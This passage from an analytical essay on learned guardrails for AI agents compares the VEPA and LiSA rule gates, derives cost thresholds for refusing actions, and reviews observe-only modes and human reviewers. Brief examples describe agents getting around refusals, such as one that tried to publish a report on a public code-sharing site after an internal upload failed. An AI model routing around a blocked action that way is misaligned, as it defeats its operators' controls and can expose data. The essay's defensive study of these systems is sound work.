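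VEPA scored highest in every row. Its lead over LiSA is clear with half the labels, where a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.09. The lead is less certain with 5% of the labels, where the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11 and so includes zero. The Hoeffding tree did worst with few labels, as expected, because it needs hundreds of cases to choose a question.

These comparisons score every method only on the events that VEPA's active rules decided, leaving out those on which VEPA abstained. The researchers state this for the main mixed-stream test, and it presumably applies to the whole table because the 50% row has the same scores as that test. When they tested each collection separately with half the labels, the active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new events by the end. They don't report the coverage with 5% of the labels, which is the row that matters most for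 a cold start. Its score of 0.79 would mean much less if the rules decided only a fifth of the events.

The test with wrong labels has the same gap. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, VEPA scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. VEPA's score fell by 0.05, slightly more than LiSA's. With this much noise, a perfect rule with 100 labelled cases would have only about a 2% chance of meeting the 5% limit. The gate should therefore have deactivated many good rules, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the F1 on the events that the remaining rules covered.

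VEPA's updates also turned fewer correct decisions into mistakes. Among events that all the methods had initially decided correctly, the error rate after updates was 3.8% for VEPA, 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER. When a language model decided the events that the rules didn't cover, so that every event counted, VEPA with this fallback still did best.

The researchers removed VEPA's parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. F1 fell by 0.03 without the evidence gate, by 0.04 when VEPA kept only its latest proposal instead of a set of good ones, and by 0.13 without the checking program. This test included every event and counted each abstention as an error.

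That scoring penalizes the gate, because holding rules back causes abstentions. Suppose the active rules cover 85% of events and get 86% of those right, so they decide 73% of all events correctly. If removing the gate raised coverage to 95% but lowered the total to 70%, the rules would be right on 74% of the events they covered. The coverage figures are invented, but they show how a small drop in the total can hide a large drop in the rules' accuracy. In practice, a language model would handle the abstentions and get many of them right, so the test doesn't measure the gate's effect on a complete guardrail.

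The gate affected average F1 more in VEPA than in LiSA with correct labels. A likely reason is that LiSA's model can ignore a bad rule, while nothing can overrule an active rule in VEPA.

### Both gates on one scale

LiSA requires 95% confidence that a rule is right at least 55% of the time, while VEPA requires only 50% confidence that a rule is right at least 95% of the time. The table's figures for both use a Beta posterior with a uniform prior.

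| Gate | Supports to contradictions | Median error | 95% upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 5 to 0 | 11% | 39% |
| LiSA | 7 to 1 | 18% | 43% |
| LiSA | 9 to 2 | 22% | 44% |
| VEPA | 13 to 0 | 5% | 19% |
| VEPA | 32 to 1 | 5% | 13% |
| VEPA | 51 to 2 | 5% | 11% |

VEPA's gate is stricter for every record here. A rule with a true accuracy of 0.7 has a 17% chance of starting with five clean cases and a 1% chance of starting with 13. But a VEPA rule that has just gained authority could still plausibly be wrong almost one time in five. Requiring 95% confidence that the error was below 5% would have taken 58 clean supports. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median instead so that the set of active rules could grow despite sparse feedback.

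If LiSA used the median instead of the 5% quantile, one clean supporting case would be enough, because the median accuracy after that case is 0.71.

Kim and colleagues prove that, at the default setting, a rule that passes their gate has an expected error of at most 50%, which is no worse than a coin toss on average. The error is at most 45% with 95% probability, and the remaining 5% of cases add at most 5 percentage points. The bound is loose, because a rule with five clean supports has an expected error of 14% under the same model. But the model assumes that the five supports are a fair sample of the rule's future cases, and LiSA's starting counts are not.

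Both systems allow separate thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow, so an operator could demand more evidence before letting actions through. Neither experiment tests this option properly. Nguyen and colleagues used the same values for both kinds of rule. Kim and colleagues found that most surviving rules soon passed any threshold they might have set, so changing the threshold made little difference over five to ten days.

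### Did VEPA's rules stay below 5% error?

A VEPA rule can be active only if its median estimated error is at most 5%, but the active rules probably got about a fifth to a quarter of their benchmark decisions wrong. This estimate comes from their F1 scores on those decisions, 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, and from the similar numbers of safe and unsafe cases in both collections. The scores are cumulative and may include a poor first round, but that would account for only a few percentage points of the difference.

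Changing conditions can't explain the gap, because the researchers shuffled the cases. Selective reporting can't either, because they chose the labelled half at random.

One likely cause is that VEPA uses the same cases to choose a rule and to judge it. The language model receives the labelled mistakes, the search keeps the proposals that best fit the labelled cases, and the gate then counts those cases as evidence. A new rule can therefore gain authority as soon as VEPA adopts it, if 13 already labelled cases fall within its scope and agree with it.

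Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a rule's record look better than its future performance. They suggest holding back part of the past evidence or counting only feedback that arrives after the rule exists. Either would activate rules more slowly and leave more events uncovered. I think the second option is worth these drawbacks for any rule that can block work by itself.

Overlapping rules could be another cause. Suppose five rules all refuse the same 95 harmful actions, and each also refuses five legitimate actions that the others allow. Each rule is right 95% of the time, but together they refuse 120 actions and are wrong about 25 of them, or 21%. A gate that tests each rule separately can't detect this higher combined error rate. The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from overlap and how much from reusing cases.

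VEPA's gate also doesn't correct for repeated checks. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time, twice the limit, has a 25% chance of making no errors in its first 13 cases. If VEPA checked the rule after every case, the rule would have a 31% chance of gaining authority at some point in the first 53. Repeated checking therefore adds about 6 percentage points, but most of the risk comes from accepting a median after so few cases. VEPA would withdraw many of these rules after their next contradiction.

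### Recorded cases and live work

Both experiments tested the guardrails on replayed benchmark cases rather than on agents at work. This made the comparisons fair, because every method was tested on the same events, but it also removed several of the difficulties that make short records misleading.

A benchmark has a label for every case, including those that the guardrail refuses, so VEPA could detect when an active rule had blocked something legitimate and deactivate the rule. In an office, the rule's record might never include the mistaken refusal. LiSA's simulation similarly assumed that someone reports every mistake by the end of the day, and that people report false refusals as reliably as leaks. Kim and colleagues note that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong.

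The simulated cold starts were also short. At the base guardrail's average score, LiSA would have received about nine reports on its first day, while the accounts department filed three in six weeks. VEPA's hardest test labelled 5% of the cases. If the mixed stream used all 3,293 cases, that would be about 165 labels, drawn evenly from every kind of action, whereas the accounts department's three were all for leaks.

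## When to enforce a rule before the evidence is in

While the accounts department spent a month collecting the 16 cases that the Wilson threshold requires, its agent would leak about four more files.

Companies that update guardrails by hand can fall behind new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor that screens conversations with language models. Staff needed from a few days to a couple of weeks to update it by hand for each new threat, and could handle only three or four threats a month, while new attack variants appeared daily.

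### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the cost of allowing a harmful action, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. If correct decisions cost nothing, allowing the action costs *p* × *L* on average and refusing it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusing is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

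If *L* = *C*, the guardrail should refuse only actions that are more likely than not to cause harm. If *L* = 1,000*C*, it should refuse any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can also bring gains or losses. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because a wrong refusal also costs more when the payment is larger. Similarly, a file that would do great damage if leaked may also be one that the auditors urgently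 need, so wrongly blocking access to it could do more harm too.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For a guardrail, *C* should be how much worse it is to refuse a legitimate action than to allow it, and *L* how much worse it is to allow a harmful action than to refuse it.

For a rule that refuses actions, the average *p* within its scope is its true accuracy, θ. So if the guardrail would otherwise allow these actions, the rule is worth enforcing when θ is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). An operator who requires a θ of 0.8 therefore treats a false refusal as four times as bad as a missed harm. VEPA's 95% limit implies that it is 19 times as bad, though VEPA can pass undecided actions to a language model instead of allowing them all.

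Few companies would value a leaked payroll file so low. The wide spreadsheet rule is right only 25% of the time, but it is still better than no rule if a leak costs more than three times as much as a false refusal. This table gives the yearly cost of each spreadsheet rule:

| Cost of a leak | No rule | Narrow rule | Rule with an exception | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = *C* | 50*C* | 44*C* | 8*C* | 150*C* |
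| *L* = 10*C* | 500*C* | 440*C* | 44*C* | 150*C* |
| *L* = 1,000*C* | 50,000*C* | 44,000*C* | 4,004*C* | 150*C* |

The rule with an exception costs the least until *L* reaches 36.5*C*. Above that, the wide rule costs less, because the exception lets four wrong files go to firms on the list.

These totals give every false refusal the same weight. The first file withheld from the auditors might lead only to a phone call, but the thirtieth might delay the company's accounts. Sending the bank the wrong file is also probably less harmful than sending payroll data to a former employee. Both are reasons to prefer the rule with an exception, if somebody can write it in time.

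### What one incident can justify

Suppose the log contains 200 actions of one kind and one of them caused harm, so *p* is about 0.5%. If the action permanently deletes a ledger and *L* is 1,000*C*, the threshold is about 0.1% and the guardrail should start refusing the action. If the action sends a payment reminder, and a mistaken reminder does about as much harm as a missing one, the threshold is about 50% and one incident in 200 is far too few to justify refusing.

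Requiring the lower bound on *p* to exceed the threshold would change the decision for the ledger. After one harmful action in 200, the exact 95% lower bound is 0.026%, which is below the threshold. A second harmful action among the same 200 would raise it to 0.18%, so an operator who used this test would have to lose another ledger before enforcing the rule.

The loss comparison uses the expected probability because mistakes in either direction do harm. But it considers only the next action, and enforcing a rule also reduces what the operator can learn about later actions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent act only if the expected loss exceeds neither a fixed limit nor the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a serious loss is low enough. A separate calculation determines whether further information would be worth gathering.

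*L* should include only harm that nothing else would prevent. *PRISM* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for assistants that decide when to offer help, by multiplying the harm of staying silent by the probability that the user needs help. If nightly backups would recover 90% of deleted ledgers, the average harm from a deletion might fall from 1,000*C* to 100*C*. The threshold would rise to about 1%, so one incident in 200 would no longer justify refusing.

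### Why rules that allow need more evidence

A rule that allows actions is right when the action is harmless, so its accuracy is 1 − *p*, which must exceed *L*/(*C* + *L*).

| Cost of a missed harm | Accuracy needed to refuse | Accuracy needed to allow |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = *C* | 50% | 50% |
| *L* = 4*C* | 20% | 80% |
| *L* = 1,000*C* | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A single accuracy threshold for both kinds of rule makes sense only if a missed harm and a false refusal are equally bad. If a missed harm is four times as bad, the λ of 0.8 suits a rule that allows actions.

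For actions where *L* is 1,000*C*, an allowing rule would need 2,998 clean cases before its exact 95% lower bound reached the required accuracy. A new rule will rarely have that many, so it is usually better to leave such actions to the base guardrail or a person.

### When severity is a guess

An operator who distrusts short records might object that this method replaces one uncertain number with another. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a leaked budget does, and a large enough guess for *L* can justify almost any refusal.

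Estimates of severity vary. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 professional users of a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. The users disagreed even about common vulnerabilities, including whether the effects would spread beyond the vulnerable component.

Ratings can be more consistent when the scale uses observable properties of an action. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded agents' actions from 0 to 6 by whether they could be undone, reached another party or granted new privileges. Three language models rated 188 recorded runs and agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). They matched a program's ratings in 86% to 97% of cases. But all three missed chains of escalating actions, such as sending a file out and then deleting it. They also rated severity slightly too high on average, so a guardrail that relied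 on their ratings would refuse somewhat too often.

Agreeing on how to rank harms also doesn't settle how many times worse one is than another, which the cost formula requires. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, assign weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27 to four tiers. The lowest contains reversible actions that affect only the user, and the highest contains irreversible ones that affect other people or money. If a false refusal had the same weight as a harm in the lowest tier, the thresholds for refusing would be 50%, 25%, 10% and 3.6%. The order of the tiers is reasonable, but the factor of three between them was chosen rather than measured.

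The exact value of *L* matters only near the break-even point. The wide spreadsheet rule breaks even with no rule at *L* = 3*C*, so estimates of 10*C* and 10,000*C* both support enforcing it. For the action that caused harm once in 200 times, the break-even point is 199*C*, so estimates of 100*C* and 1,000*C* lead to opposite decisions. An operator can calculate this point first and then ask staff whether the loss from a missed harm would be larger or smaller.

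A fixed accuracy threshold still relies on an unexamined guess about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Assigning severity to broad classes of action before any incident should make it harder for people to inflate *L* after a frightening one.

### Running a rule without letting it block

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes an observe-only mode in Amazon's platform for agents. The system evaluates each policy in this mode alongside the active ones and counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. The operator can then promote the policy to enforcement, and can later demote it without deleting it.

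A count of changed outcomes doesn't show whether the changes would have been right. The wide spreadsheet rule would change about 16 decisions in a month, and someone would have to label them to find out that about 12 were legitimate. A count of zero can also mislead if the month contained none of the work the policy would block.

The log also doesn't record what an agent would have done after a refusal. An agent that can't attach a spreadsheet might paste the figures into the email. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two proposed guardrails that let an agent try again after a refusal. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either one, so the researchers had to restart the affected runs from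 the point of refusal.

Observe-only mode is also a poor choice when the next incident could be irreversible. Superagent's *Creating rules*, the documentation for a product that monitors coding agents, describes four rules that block by default: those against deleting the root or home directory, destructive disk operations, programs that copy themselves until the computer stops responding, and forcibly ending every accessible process. All other rules only monitor by default, even if their severity is labeled "critical". The four exceptions fit the cost formula because these actions can do great damage and a coding agent seldom has a legitimate reason to take them.

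Optimizely's *Configure Execution Guardrails* describes a fixed schedule for the company's marketing agents. The system learns an agent's normal behaviour from its first 20 successful runs, issues warnings during the next 30, and can stop runs only after that. If a legitimate kind of task makes up 5% of the agent's work, it has a 36% chance of being absent from the first 20 runs and an 8% chance of being absent from all 50.

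A new version of the agent inherits the old version's baseline and doesn't return to learning mode, which avoids a cold start after every small edit. But if the new version takes on audits for the first time, the guardrail would compare them with a baseline that contains no audits. Users can exclude unusual runs from the baseline, which is also useful for removing runs that finished successfully but sent a file to the wrong person.

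### Asking a person

A guardrail can also pause an action until a person approves or rejects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the expected harm from an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't spread, reviewing every action is best when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and reviewing none is best when it is lower. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing only some of the actions can be best.

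This comparison leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. For the action with a 0.5% chance of harm and *L* = 1,000*C*, the expected loss is 5*C* from allowing it and about 1*C* from refusing it. If a review adds a loss of 0.1*C*, asking a perfect reviewer has an expected loss of only 0.1*C*. But if the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the expected loss from asking is 4.4*C*, much worse than refusing. A reviewer who never refuses legitimate actions would have to catch at least 82% of harmful ones for asking to be better than refusing.

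People often approve agent actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts in which an agent was exceeding its task, depending on how the permission system worked. Anthropic found that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

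*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that because reviewers tire, sending them every action can be less safe than sending them only some. People may do better with fewer, more substantial questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of its agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of the rejected plans may have been unhelpful rather than unsafe. An accounts clerk who receives four spreadsheet questions a week might therefore catch far more problems than a developer who clicks through dozens of prompts a day.

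### Temporary rules and the base guardrail

If waiting is too dangerous and asking is too unreliable, the operator can enforce a rule for a limited time. In two weeks, the wide spreadsheet rule would refuse about eight requests, about two of them leaks and six legitimate. If somebody reviewed each refusal the same day, the company would prevent the leaks, release the legitimate files a few hours late, and learn that the rule was too wide. The rule would then expire unless someone narrowed or renewed it.

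An expiry date helps only if renewal requires a decision. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked, rules accumulated because people seldom removed them. For a rule against irreversible actions, the operator should schedule the review for before the expiry date, so that protection doesn't lapse while a reviewer is away.

A candidate rule can also remain inactive while the base guardrail decides. Email filters have long worked this way. Apache SpamAssassin's *Bayes doesn't seem to be working for me!* explains that the program runs without its learned filter until it has seen 200 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones.

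The developers chose this minimum because many people run the filter without supervision, and they found in experiments that lower minimums needed more "babysitting". As few as ten messages can work if the user expects occasional mistakes and corrects them, so the amount of evidence needed depends partly on how closely someone will watch the filter. The accounts department's three reports would meet neither minimum, because none of them is about a legitimate email.

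A fallback works only if the learned component can decline a request. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes agents that turn repeated tasks into scripts, called habits. A guard decides whether a script covers a new request, and if it declines, the agent reasons through the request instead. The guard accepted 39 of 40 questions in new wording, and 1 of those 39 answers was wrong (2.6%). It accepted 50 of 80 questions designed to lie near the limits of what the scripts could handle, and 13 of those 50 answers were wrong (26%). These errors are hard to notice because, once the guard accepts a request, the agent skips the reasoning that might have caught them.

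### An acceptance test that stopped all learning

In another experiment, Weber and Taneja found that an acceptance test can prevent a system from ever leaving its cold start. A learned guard decided whether an agent should look up information before answering a question. It stored corrected cases and followed the most similar ones. The acceptance test required each new version of the guard to perform no worse than the current one, within a set margin.

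With an empty memory, the guard treated every question the same way, which was right often enough to produce a mediocre score. A version with a handful of corrections scored slightly worse, so it failed the test. Every other batch of corrections failed the same way, so the memory was still empty at the end. Someone looking only at the results would have concluded that the guard couldn't learn.

Keeping the corrections from rejected batches didn't solve the problem. Corrections record only mistakes, and a guard that answers everything directly can make only the mistake of not looking something up. One version collected 69 corrections, all in favour of looking things up. A guard using a memory built from them would look everything up instead.

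The fix was to record decisions that had caused no apparent problem as well, so that the guard had examples of both kinds. This raised its accuracy by 0.131, but repeated runs of the same configuration differed by up to 0.118, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The guard improved little, if at all, on types of question it hadn't seen.

The accounts department's reports are one-sided in the same way. If the department discards its reports whenever a rule fails, or never records legitimate deliveries, a strict threshold could keep rejecting candidate rules indefinitely. Lowering the threshold would let rules through but wouldn't correct the imbalance.

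A second kind of guard in the same study did learn, and its error rate fell from 38.2% to 23.7%. Within that total, unnecessary lookups fell by 21.6 percentage points, while answers that lacked a necessary source rose by 7.1 points. The change was therefore an improvement only if a missing source was less than about three times as harmful as an unnecessary lookup. Weber and Taneja don't treat the rise in missing sources as established, because it is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but it occurred in all six runs.

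### Borrowed evidence

An operator can shorten a cold start by using knowledge from elsewhere. Expert rules are the simplest source, and Superagent supplies a catalogue of them. These rules can cover dangers the company hasn't met yet, but the experts who wrote them don't know its auditors. Experts can also misjudge how broad a rule should be, as the starting rules in AUTOSPEC showed.

An informative prior expresses such knowledge in numbers. A Beta(8, 2) prior has a mean of 0.8 and is equivalent to a uniform prior plus seven supports and one contradiction. Under it, a new rule has a 2% chance of being wrong more than half the time. Its 5% quantile is 0.57, so every new rule would pass LiSA's threshold of 0.55 before deciding any cases.

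Enforcing a rule before the evidence is in might be reasonable if earlier rules from the same source had usually been about 80% accurate. For the wide spreadsheet rule, which is right 25% of the time, the estimated accuracy would typically stay above 50% for the first 12 randomly chosen cases.

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tested good and bad starting values in an agent that learns how to manage its memory. Of the first 30 tasks, the agent succeeded on 14 (46.7%) with good values, ten (33.3%) with none and eight (26.7%) with deliberately wrong ones. These counts are small, so the evidence is weak, but the order is what one would expect. The agent also took longest to recover when it started with wrong values, at 68 tasks compared with 52 with none.

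Records from similar deployments can mislead when the similarity is superficial. At the company whose auditors use a secure portal, the wide spreadsheet rule might have 100 supports and no contradictions. If the accounts department added that record to its own at full weight, the rule's estimated accuracy would stay above 50% for about 200 local cases, or a year. If it counted every ten borrowed cases as one, the estimate would fall below 50% after about 20 local cases, or five weeks.

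Borrowing a policy from another task can still save time. In *AgensFlow* (2026), a system for coordinating agents started on security advisories with a policy learned from reports about computer failures. This reduced the resources needed for early exploration. The improvement in quality appeared substantial with one model judge but was smaller with three.

A borrowed record can also be flawed. Godec (2025), in *No more BAYES hits after upgrades*, describes copying a SpamAssassin database to a new server. It contained millions of legitimate messages but only several thousand spam messages, so most words looked legitimate. Both totals were far above the required minimum of 200, so the minimum did not prevent the problem. A borrowed rule can also fail when the new users word things differently. One of Weber and Taneja's earlier guards, which matched phrases from its training questions, recognised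 none of 40 paraphrases, so a rule that works with one company's vocabulary may do nothing at another.

### Synthetic cases and updates that can be undone

When real cases are scarce, a language model can generate more. Sangfor's system starts with at least 30 examples of a threat and expands them into about 4,000 training cases, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless cases closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail learns to distinguish requests for betting advice from requests for help to stop betting.

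A person confirms each threat before the system acts on it. The system then checks the invented cases and trains a new version of the guardrail. It deploys the new version only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has not fallen by more than five percentage points on any earlier threat. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

Ming and colleagues report that the system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice. The models that invented the cases were weak in that language, so inventing more couldn't help much. The published tests covered six of the threats and used mostly real traffic, separate from the starting examples, so they are much better evidence than a high score on invented cases.

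For a learned rule, 4,000 invented cases are weaker evidence than 4,000 observations. A model could invent 1,000 leaks based on the accounts department's three reports, and the spreadsheet rule would give the correct result for all of them. Invented cases are more useful for finding situations that contradict the rule. Asked for legitimate reasons to send a spreadsheet outside the company, the model may well suggest an audit, and an employee can confirm in a minute that the company has one.

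Sangfor also trains every new version from the original base model, using the accumulated data from all rounds, instead of modifying the version in use. If a round turns out badly, the company can drop it without affecting later versions. An operator of learned rules could likewise keep the base guardrail unchanged and rebuild the rule set from stored cases. Enforcing a refusing rule early is then less risky, because the operator can remove the rule and release the files it held back. Removing a rule that allowed too much helps less, since it won't retrieve a payroll file that has already gone out.
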